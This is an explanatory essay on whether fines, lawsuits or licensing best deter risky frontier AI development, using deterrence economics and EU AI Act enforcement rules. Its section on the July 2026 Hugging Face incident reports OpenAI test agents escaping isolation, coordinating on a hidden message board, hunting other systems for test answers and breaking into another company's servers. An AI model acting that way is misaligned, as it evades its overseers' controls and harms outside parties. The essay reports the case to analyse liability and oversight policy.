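# Fines, Liability and Licensing for Frontier AI Developers: Which Deters Risky Development

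## Fines, lawsuits and licences: what each one is

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. These models write software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long computer tasks on their own. A government that wants such a company to take fewer risks with other people's safety can use any or all of three tools: fine it for breaking rules, let the people it injures sue it, or require it to get a licence from an authority before going ahead.

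Laws on frontier AI are new and differ between jurisdictions. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order them to fix faults, and fine them (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). At the federal level, the United States relies on voluntary promises, including an accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed with President Trump in September 2026. Members of Congress had still not agreed in December on the core of a binding law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). American courts can already hear a claim from someone a company has injured, without a new statute.

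### Why a developer may take too much risk

A developer that releases a model early keeps the sales, the investors and the lead over its rivals, but if the model then does damage, much of the loss falls on people who had no say in the decision. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and the case for fines, lawsuits or licences starts from it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil makes it central in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), where he argues that training and deploying frontier models creates risks, some of them catastrophic, that the developers do not bear.

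A made-up example shows how this can affect a decision. Suppose a last round of safety tests would cost a developer $100 million in delay, and skipping it would raise the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost strangers $20 billion and the company $1 billion in repairs and lost business. On average, then, skipping the tests costs strangers $200 million and the company $10 million. The tests are worth doing if everyone's losses are counted, since they cost $100 million and avert an average of $210 million in losses. But the company itself comes out $90 million ahead on average by skipping them, so it could make that choice without being reckless or misjudging the odds.

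Weil concedes to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whom he was answering, that developers do not capture all the good their models do either. If outsiders gain a great deal from a new model, a company that considers only its own profit may also develop too little, and making it pay for every harm could discourage work that the public would want. Weil replies that governments should pay for the good directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, rather than give companies a hidden subsidy by excusing them from paying for harm. This reply is strongest where a precaution takes away little of the benefit, as with a few more weeks of testing, and weaker where safety means holding back a useful model for years.

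Weil argues that AI risk is harder to tax than carbon. Carbon dioxide emissions can be measured, and economists can estimate how much each tonne adds to climate damage, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. With AI, it is hard to say in advance how much danger a laboratory's decision adds, but the resulting harm can more often be traced to a particular system and its maker. Weil's counter-example is a company that publishes a model from which a competitor learns, leading the competitor to rush out an unsafe system. No court would hold the first company liable for the harm that system causes.

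### The three instruments

An *administrative fine* is money that a regulator orders a company to pay to the state for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was hurt. A company that never wrote a safety document it was required to give the regulator can be fined even if its model has worked perfectly. The American counterpart is the *civil penalty*, which an attorney general usually has to ask a court to impose.

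*Tort liability* is the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully injured. A court can impose it only if someone who was injured sues. Under the ordinary standard, negligence, the claimant must also show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company must pay for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was.

Under *licensing*, the law forbids an activity until an authority permits it, so the developer has to make its case before it starts. Much depends on which activity the law names, because a licence to sell a model is very different from a licence to train it or run it in a laboratory. The applicant may pay a fee, but the main pressure on it comes from the delay and the risk of refusal.

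| | Fine | Liability | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A broken rule | An injury | A developer's wish to proceed |
| When it acts | After the breach, with or without harm | After the harm | Before the activity |
| Who decides | A regulator, or a court at an attorney general's request | A court, at the injured person's request | The licensing authority |
| Who receives the money | The state | The injured person | Nobody, apart from any fee to the authority |

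The second row describes when the law steps in, but a company may change its behaviour much sooner. Weil argues that in lawsuits, the expectation of having to pay shapes a developer's decisions, because the award comes too late to affect the decision that led to it. The same is true of fines.

Real laws also combine features of fines, lawsuits and licences. The Commission can order a company to correct a fault as well as fine it. A court can issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, without awarding damages. A licensing law needs some penalty for those who go ahead without a licence. Weil himself proposes a mixture, in which a developer must carry insurance that increases with the dangerous abilities of its models. A company that could neither get insurance nor raise the capital to cover itself could not deploy, so the insurer would act much like a licensing authority.

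### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. An agent is a model that works through a task on a computer step by step, without a person approving each action.

OpenAI, the company responsible, gives its fullest account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran the agents on isolated virtual computers and meant to keep most of them apart and off the internet. The agents got round both restrictions. They left messages for each other, reached the open internet, and searched other companies' systems for answers to test questions they could not solve. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, they entered Hugging Face's servers and spread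 through them.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the hack, but only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page report focuses on how the agents coordinated the attack through a secret message board.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. The notice contains no estimate of the cost. OpenAI's later account adds that its agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained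 some private data and copied part of it into a public dataset. They also took control of an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its investigators connected the alarm to the attack the next day. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* observed. That first statement, covered in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. The August account attributed most of the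 attack to an internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol agents.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story from September, reported that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, had found traces of OpenAI agents hijacking two Hugging Face user accounts and testing the site as early as 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the traces saw no evidence that the agents got in during this earlier attempt. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. In other cases, it acknowledged its agents' actions only after outsiders had reported them.

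OpenAI also had warnings from inside the company. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board, as well as forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what the board was. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signals.

OpenAI ran these evaluations without two protections it had. One was the set of instructions and controls around the customer version of ChatGPT, which, in tests after the incident, could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The other was software that reads the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI believes the current version of that software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Both estimates are OpenAI's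 own, made with hindsight.

The harm came mainly from a model that OpenAI was testing and had not intended to release to the public. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents that took part were also running in OpenAI's own evaluations, with reduced safeguards. No customer had asked for the attack or misused a product. A rule that applies only once a model goes on sale would not have covered the main model.

### What OpenAI changed, and who has made a claim

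OpenAI locked away the research model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. It also paused part of the training of its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold when it published its August account. It now requires staff to monitor the reasoning of models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they are given tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the work has come at "significant cost", without giving a sum. The company therefore bore part of the loss itself, as the developer in the example would.

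No payment from OpenAI to Hugging Face is publicly known. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said on the day of OpenAI's admission that he saw no malicious intent. A week later, according to *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026), he asked for complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for developers and researchers to build defences with. He did not ask for cash. According to a Russian summary of his CNN interview, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), he chose not to sue because he thought cooperation mattered more than conflict, and because a company of about 200 people had neither the means nor the wish to spend years litigating against the largest developers. He called the talks with OpenAI good. No criminal investigation of OpenAI was known as of early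 August, according to the same article.

On 29 September a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a California state court. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group relies on the state's unfair competition law and says the incident forced it to divert work and resources. It wants an injunction to stop OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, or causing such access. The complaint uses an economists' term, accusing OpenAI of "externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions. OpenAI says the suit is without merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). No ruling or settlement has come to light since.

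As for fines, the Commission's power to impose them on model providers began on 2 August, three weeks after the break-in.

### How large the developers are

The best revenue figures are for Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances because in November 2026 it became the first frontier developer to list its shares. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives booked revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. AI companies often quote a run rate instead, which scales up the sales of a recent month or quarter to a full year. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports $16.3 billion for the first half, which leaves about $17 billion for the third quarter, a run rate of roughly $68 billion. Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 was $4.59 billion. EU law ties its largest fines to a company's turnover,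 meaning its total sales in a financial year, so the choice of year can change the base for a fine about fifteenfold.

Investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion at the opening share price on 19 November, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed that day at just over $97. That drop lowered the valuation by about an eighth.

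Anthropic lost $104 billion in the same nine months, but Observer attributes about $94 billion of that to an accounting charge. The charge arose because the company's convertible notes and similar instruments became more valuable as its own valuation rose, and no cash left the business. In its latest quarter, its operating loss was 3 per cent of revenue. It has also committed to about $900 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027.

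## How a penalty changes a developer's choice

The developer in the earlier example came out $90 million ahead on average by skipping its last safety tests, because strangers would bear most of the damage from an accident. If it knew it would have to compensate those strangers in full, skipping the tests would cost it $210 million on average and running them $100 million, so a company interested only in profit would run them. Real penalties are less certain, and often smaller than the harm. Economists who study deterrence ask how large and how likely a payment must be to change the decision.

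### Probability times size

Economists usually start from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from doing so than from any other use of their time and money. On this view, offenders have different costs and benefits from other people but need not have unusual characters. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion, traffic offences and white-collar crime as well as theft and murder, so it extends easily to a company that leaves out a safety measure the law requires.

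Suppose a developer gains Y by breaking a rule, and the authorities impose a penalty of f with probability p. On average, the developer keeps Y − pf, where pf is the expected penalty. If a company has a one in ten chance of paying a $1 billion fine, the expected penalty is $100 million, the same as for a $200 million fine with an even chance.

A risk-neutral company, meaning one that cares only about its average result, would treat those two fines as equal. Becker's fuller formula, pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), allows for other attitudes to risk, where U is the value the offender puts on a sum of money. Offenders who dislike risk respond more to a bigger fine, and those who enjoy risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment. Becker cited two studies of serious crimes, such as burglary and car theft, in American states. The chance of punishment usually had the larger effect in those studies,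 but a company deciding on a safety budget may well behave differently.

Catching more offenders requires more investigators and courts, whereas a fine only moves money from the offender to the state. Becker showed that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is therefore to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. He also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh, which limits this policy in practice. The law may also cap fines, and once a fine reaches the cap, a regulator can raise the expected penalty only by making punishment more likely.

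### When a precaution pays

Accidents need a slightly different calculation, because a careful company can still have one. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, writes x for what a company spends on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident, which falls as spending rises, and h for the harm if one happens. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible, so the company should keep spending until another dollar of care would prevent less than a dollar of harm on average.

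The company minimises a different sum, x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}, where q is the chance that the victims sue and min{h, y} is the smaller of the harm, h, and the company's assets, y. If victims always sue and the company can always pay, the two sums are identical, and the company chooses the right amount of care without a regulator's instructions. If either condition fails, it spends too little.

Most decisions about AI safety concern a particular measure rather than a sliding scale of spending. For a safeguard that costs c a year and lowers the yearly probability of an accident by Δp, the conditions become:

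- Society gains from the safeguard if c < Δp × h.
- A company that faces lawsuits gains from it if c < Δp × q × min{h, y}.
- A company that faces a fine F for leaving it out gains from it if c < d × F, where d is the chance that the regulator punishes the omission.

### A safeguard against a $500 billion harm

In an invented example, a developer has $100 billion in assets and $30 billion in yearly turnover. A safeguard would cost it $200 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $500 billion harm from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Unlike in the earlier example, the harm would exceed the developer's assets. The safeguard prevents an average of $500 million in harm a year, so society gains $300 million a year after its cost.

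A company that had to pay for all the harm, and could afford to, would install the safeguard. This company can lose at most $100 billion, even if a court awards $500 billion. Without the safeguard, it expects to pay an average of $200 million a year (0.2 per cent of $100 billion), and with it, $100 million. The safeguard therefore saves the company $100 million but costs $200 million, so the company leaves it out.

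Economists call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay all the damages it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety.

Now suppose that the law requires the safeguard, and that the fine for leaving it out is 3 per cent of turnover, or $900 million. The developer is better off installing it if the chance of being fined is above 200/900, or about 22 per cent. The fine is less than a five-hundredth of the possible harm, but it can deter the developer when the prospect of a claim for the full harm does not, because the regulator can impose it even in a year without an accident.

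Several assumptions lie behind these results:

- The developer is risk-neutral and knows the true probabilities.
- In the lawsuit calculation, liability is strict, victims always sue, and the company loses nothing beyond what it pays them.
- In the fine calculation, the fine is the only sanction. The regulator imposes it in full, once for each year of omission, and never fines a company that has the safeguard.

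The assets figure also refers to the amount the company could be made to pay. Investors recently valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion, but that valuation reflects hopes of future profit, and the disaster that led to the claims could wipe out much of it.

The next table varies the chance of punishment. Its last column gives the fine at which the developer would break even, both as an amount and as a share of its turnover.

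| Chance of punishment | Expected penalty from a $900m fine | Does the safeguard pay? | Break-even fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $45m | No | $4bn (13.3%) |
| 10% | $90m | No | $2bn (6.7%) |
| 22.2% | $200m | Break-even | $900m (3%) |
| 50% | $450m | Yes | $400m (1.3%) |
| 100% | $900m | Yes | $200m (0.7%) |

A developer's turnover matters as much as the chance of detection. A fine of 3 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion would be about $138 million, so the company would save money by leaving out the safeguard even if punishment were certain. At its recent run rate of $68 billion a year, the same percentage would be about $2 billion, and a 10 per cent chance of punishment would be enough to make the safeguard the cheaper choice.

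For lawsuits, the company's assets and the chance of being sued matter instead. The safeguard costs $200 million, and the table shows how much it would save the developer on average.

| What the developer could pay | Saving if victims always sue | Saving if they sue half the time |
|---|---|---|
| $30bn | $30m | $15m |
| $100bn | $100m | $50m |
| $200bn | $200m | $100m |
| $400bn | $400m | $200m |
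| $500bn or more | $500m | $250m |

If victims are certain to sue, the developer must have more than $200 billion at stake for the safeguard to be worth its cost. If they sue half the time, it must have more than $400 billion at stake. If the chance of a lawsuit is below 40 per cent, the safeguard is not worth its cost, however wealthy the developer is.

The condition for the fine does not include the harm h. A $900 million fine with a 50 per cent chance of punishment would persuade the developer to spend $200 million on a useless safeguard as readily as on a good one, but would not persuade it to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that prevented $5 billion of harm. A fine therefore works only as well as the rule it enforces, whereas a company liable for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for the best precautions itself.

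### Negligence, and whether to run the model at all

Shavell found that limited assets weaken incentives less under negligence than under strict liability, because reasonable care removes liability under negligence but only makes payment less likely under strict liability. If a court would treat the safeguard as part of reasonable care, installing it would remove the developer's whole expected bill of $200 million, which equals the safeguard's cost. A developer with $150 billion at stake would install the safeguard under negligence, because doing so would remove an expected bill of $300 million, but not under strict liability, where it would save only $150 million.

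This advantage shrinks if a court excuses the company for accidents that the safeguard would not have prevented. In the example, half of the accidents are of this kind, and excusing them reduces the incentive to what strict liability provides.

Negligence has its own weakness. A company can take every reasonable precaution and still do too much of a dangerous activity, as Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents*. Even with the safeguard, the model in the example causes an average of $500 million of harm a year. The safeguard costs another $200 million, so running the model is worthwhile for society only if it brings in more than $700 million a year, assuming the company receives all the benefit. But a developer that has installed the safeguard, whether to avoid being found negligent or to avoid a fine, has to cover only the $200 million. Under strict liability, a developer with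 $100 billion in assets would skip the safeguard and expect to pay $200 million in damages. In all three cases, the developer would run a model that brought in $400 million a year, even though society would lose by it.

Courts could in principle ask whether the company should have run the model at all, but they rarely ask such questions. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) gives the example of a road accident, where a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding but not whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects courts to check whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build such a system given how little anyone knew about making it safe. He therefore prefers strict liability.

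### The case for lawsuits or rules in frontier AI

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984), Shavell argues that whether lawsuits or safety rules work better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. He concluded that lawsuits suit most ordinary accidents and that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation; frontier AI has features of both.

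Developers know more about their own models than anyone else, which favours lawsuits over regulation. In Shavell's formal model, a regulator cannot see how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard for all companies. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous, while a company facing liability can adjust its care to its own risk. Weil adds that experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a regulator has to settle that question before writing a rule, whereas a court can wait to see what harm occurs.

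This argument is weaker for frontier AI than for road transport. There are only a few frontier developers, so a regulator could study each one and set different requirements. Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something about the risk that the companies do not. If companies underestimate the danger, liability gives them too little reason to be careful. A regulator that received incident reports from every developer might notice a pattern that no single company could. Companies also do not always act on what their staff have seen, as when OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in.

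**Ability to pay.** OpenAI could surely have compensated Hugging Face. Even the $100 million worth of computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive requested would be a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, so limited assets are no objection to lawsuits over harms on that scale. They are a serious objection when the harm is $500 billion, because even a very rich company can have too little to lose for the threat of a lawsuit to deter it.

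Shavell worried that those who cause harm may escape a lawsuit, especially when the harm is hard to trace or spread over many people, as with pollution. An attack by AI agents can also be hard to trace. Hugging Face learned from OpenAI who was responsible for the attack on it. It still chose not to sue, partly because of the cost, and the injunction a public interest group later asked for would not compensate it. If a damages claim does not follow even when responsibility is clear and the victim is known, the chance of one is well below 100 per cent, which favours rules over liability.

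In theory, courts could make up for harms that victims never sue over by awarding more in the cases they do hear. If victims sue a quarter of the time, damages under Shavell's formula would be four times the harm. For a $500 billion harm, that raises damages to $2 trillion, but a developer that can pay only $100 billion would lose the same $100 billion either way.

**Running costs.** Courts spend money only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to watch companies all the time. This favours lawsuits when accidents are rare, though each case is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on lawyers, litigants' time and other costs for every dollar a victim receives. A regulator would also have only a few frontier developers to watch. In the example, society gains $300 million a year from the safeguard, so a regulator could spend a good deal on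 supervising one company and still leave society better off.

The best argument for lawsuits is that developers know more than regulators do. But developers can pay only so much in damages, which is the best argument for using rules to prevent the largest harms. They may also escape being sued, which is another reason for rules. Lawsuits cost only slightly less to run than rules when there are so few companies to watch.

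### Rivals, managers and reputation

The example so far assumes that the safeguard costs $200 million whatever other companies do. In a race it may cost much more. If installing it delayed a release by a month and customers moved to a rival, the developer might lose $1 billion. It would then lose less by skipping the safeguard, even if it were certain to be fined $900 million. A rule that delayed every competitor by the same month would reduce the loss from waiting, because no rival could use the time to take customers.

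Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI companies invest too little in safety research, partly because they must pay for it upfront while rivals share in the results. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and he favours compulsory insurance, one possible remedy for limited assets. His account of competition does not depend on that proposal. A penalty for causing harm gives a developer a reason to do safety research, but rivals may still get much of the benefit.

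The formulas also treat a company as one person. In practice, shareholders bear the cost of a fine, while an executive may earn a bonus from an early release and leave before anything goes wrong. A penalty large enough to worry shareholders changes that executive's decision only if the shareholders notice the risk and can control managers. Shavell suggests criminal liability where the threat of losing money is too weak, although he notes that punishments such as imprisonment are costly for society.

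Managers may also underestimate the risk. Trout expects overconfidence in a young industry with many venture-backed companies. Suppose managers believe the safeguard reduces the chance of disaster by 0.02 percentage points rather than 0.1. Then even a developer that could pay the full $500 billion would expect the safeguard to save only $100 million and would leave it out. A fine for omitting it would still work, because the company would have to pay whether or not its managers believed in the danger.

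Reputation can make a company more careful without any penalty, because customers who fear being hurt by a product can buy another one. Trout points out that this pressure is much weaker when the victims aren't the company's customers. One of his examples, written before the Hugging Face break-in, is a model that escapes to other servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. Hugging Face could not protect itself by refusing to buy the model that broke in, because that model had not been released.

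A bad enough accident might still turn the public and governments against all AI companies. Trout compares it to Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. Since every developer would suffer, each has a reason to want the others to be careful, but it counts only its own share of the damage when deciding how careful to be. Fear for its reputation also cannot make up for the missing incentive in the example, because if claims have already taken all of the developer's $100 billion, its owners have nothing left to lose from a damaged reputation.

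## How the EU AI Act fines model developers

The fine in the safeguard example, 3 per cent of yearly turnover, is the most the EU can charge a large developer for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under the Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, national authorities oversee most products that use AI, while the European Commission oversees general-purpose models through its AI Office. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes this arrangement as a hybrid. According to the Commission, the rules on general-purpose models apply to any company that places one on the EU market, wherever it is based, so American developers must follow them if they want European customers.

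### What a developer has to do

The Commission publishes the Act online, article by article, as amended up to 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider, meaning a company that places a model on the market, must:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
- tell companies that build products on the model enough about its abilities and limits for them to follow the law themselves;
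- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it trained the model on.

The Act places further duties on developers of the most capable models, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model falls into this category automatically above a set threshold. The Commission can also add models to it, and its guidance on AI agents explains that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

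Article 55 sets out the extra duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* explains that a provider must test its model by state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also track and report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* lists loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents among the dangers that concern the Commission.

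These duties have applied since August 2025 to models placed on the market from then on. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can easily check whether a company has published a training summary, but judging whether it has done enough about a systemic risk is harder. In the safeguard example, the law required the exact safeguard the developer wanted to leave out. But Article 55 does not list safeguards, so the Commission would have to show that leaving this one out breached a general duty. A developer with a plausible argument that its other measures were enough would be much less likely to be fined than one that had published no training summary.

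### The Code of Practice as evidence

A voluntary Code of Practice supplies some of the missing detail by turning the duties into concrete steps. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but Meta had not signed as of May 2026 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written to fit a particular law, a provider may point to the Code to show that it complies. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume it complies unless they can show otherwise. A recital (an explanatory note) in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that signing the Code brings no such presumption. The Commission can therefore still find a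 signatory's work under the Code inadequate.

Companies that reject the Code have the same duties, but under *Article 55* they must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Christoph reports that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information.

The Code can also change the size of a fine, because the Commission must take into account any commitments a company made under it. This does not guarantee a lower fine. If a company signed the Code and then ignored it, its breach would be easier to prove, because a specific promise is easier to check than a general duty. The Commission could also treat the broken promise as a reason for a larger fine.

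### How a case would proceed

Suppose the invented developer, with its $30 billion in turnover, leaves out the safeguard, and a company that builds products on its model complains to the AI Office. The Office would probably begin with an informal discussion, known as a technical compliance dialogue. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases they do not resolve.

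If the developer's answers were unsatisfactory, the Commission could send it a formal request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the developer must provide and by when, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

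If the company's documents don't show how dangerous the model is without the safeguard, the AI Office could test the model itself. *Article 92* of the Act allows an evaluation when the company's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedural rules. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own staff have, including the model's weights and source code. It can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. It can also appoint outside experts, after considering their links with the developer and its rivals over at least the previous 12 months.

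Christoph doubts that the AI Office has the resources for its task. He says that the unit responsible for systemic-risk models has few staff and that qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

If the tests confirmed the danger, the Commission could order the developer to act. The European Commission's *Article 93* covers three kinds of order:

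- to comply with Article 53, or with Article 54 on foreign providers' representatives in the EU;
- to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern";
- to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The first item does not include Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission therefore seems unable to rely on documents alone to order the developer to install the safeguard, and would have to evaluate the model first. It could still fine the developer for breaching Article 55, and its power to restrict or withdraw a model does not expressly depend on an evaluation.

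The developer might prefer to settle by offering to install the safeguard. The Commission can make this commitment binding and close the proceedings, but it can reopen them if the developer breaks the commitment.

For many developers, losing European customers would cost more than a fine. If the invented developer made a fifth of its sales in the EU, a six-month withdrawal would cost it $3 billion in revenue, over three times the maximum fine of $900 million. The lost profit would be smaller, because the company would save on computing, but some customers might never come back. A withdrawal would also hurt European businesses that relied on the model, which could make the Commission reluctant to order one.

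In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens fining proceedings. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage and a first look at the evidence suggests a breach of the Act.

### What the Commission can fine

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- breaches the relevant rules of the Act;
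- fails to answer a request for information, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers;
- fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
- fails to give access to a model for an evaluation.

A company that broke a rule despite taking proper care should therefore escape a fine.

The maximum fine in all four cases is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. This shared maximum removes one reason to hide evidence. If the maximum were lower for refusing an evaluation than for a safety breach, a company could save money by keeping evaluators out to conceal a serious breach.

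The Commission sets the fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The fine must be proportionate but large enough to deter. A long breach can bring the fine closer to the maximum but cannot raise the maximum. Suppose the developer went without its $200 million-a-year safeguard for five years and the Commission then fined it once. The developer would have saved $1 billion and paid at most $900 million, so it would come out ahead even if it were certain to be fined. The earlier calculation avoided this problem by assuming a new fine for each year without the safeguard. Article 101 does not make clear whether the Commission could fine a continuing breach repeatedly, or add together fines for several kinds of breach.

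A daily penalty would keep pressure on a developer until it complied. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments when explaining how to set the amount, but its opening sentence grants only the power to impose fines. A different provision explicitly lets the AI Office impose periodic payments, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75c AI Act Non-compliance, fines and periodic penalty payments* shows, but it concerns AI systems. A system is the finished product, such as a chatbot, and the July amendments put the AI Office in charge of systems that a company builds on its own model. On the plain wording, a developer could therefore face a daily penalty over its chatbot but not over the model inside it. The compliance guide *EU AI Act penalties enforcement* calculates a ceiling of about €1.4 million a day, or €500 million a year, for a company with €10 billion in turnover.

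Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually read the rest of the evidence under confidentiality terms. The company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

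The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

### What 3 per cent comes to

The percentage applies to the worldwide turnover of the whole corporate group, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act*. Google's group is Alphabet, so advertising revenue counts as well as AI revenue. Christoph puts 3 per cent of Alphabet's turnover at more than €9 billion. Anthropic's maximum fine, based on its 2025 revenue, is $138 million. The same breach could therefore cost Google over sixty times as much, even if the two companies' models were equally dangerous.

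OpenAI's turnover is less certain, so the table uses an assumed range. Its maximum rises by $300 million for every $10 billion of turnover.

| Company | Turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 turnover | $4.59bn | $138m |
| Anthropic, 2026 turnover (projected) | about $50bn | about $1.5bn |
| OpenAI (assumed range) | $10bn–$20bn | $300m–$600m |
| Alphabet | over €300bn | over €9bn |

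The projection for Anthropic adds the $33.2 billion in sales from its first nine months to a fourth quarter equal to the third, at $17 billion. If "the preceding year" means the year before the Commission's decision, Anthropic's maximum fine would rise about elevenfold on 1 January 2027, even with no change in the law or in its conduct. Until then, the maximum would equal about 18 hours of its recent sales.

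The 2025 maximum fine is too low to make the $200 million safeguard worth its cost. With a maximum of $1.5 billion, a 13 per cent chance of the full fine would justify the expense.

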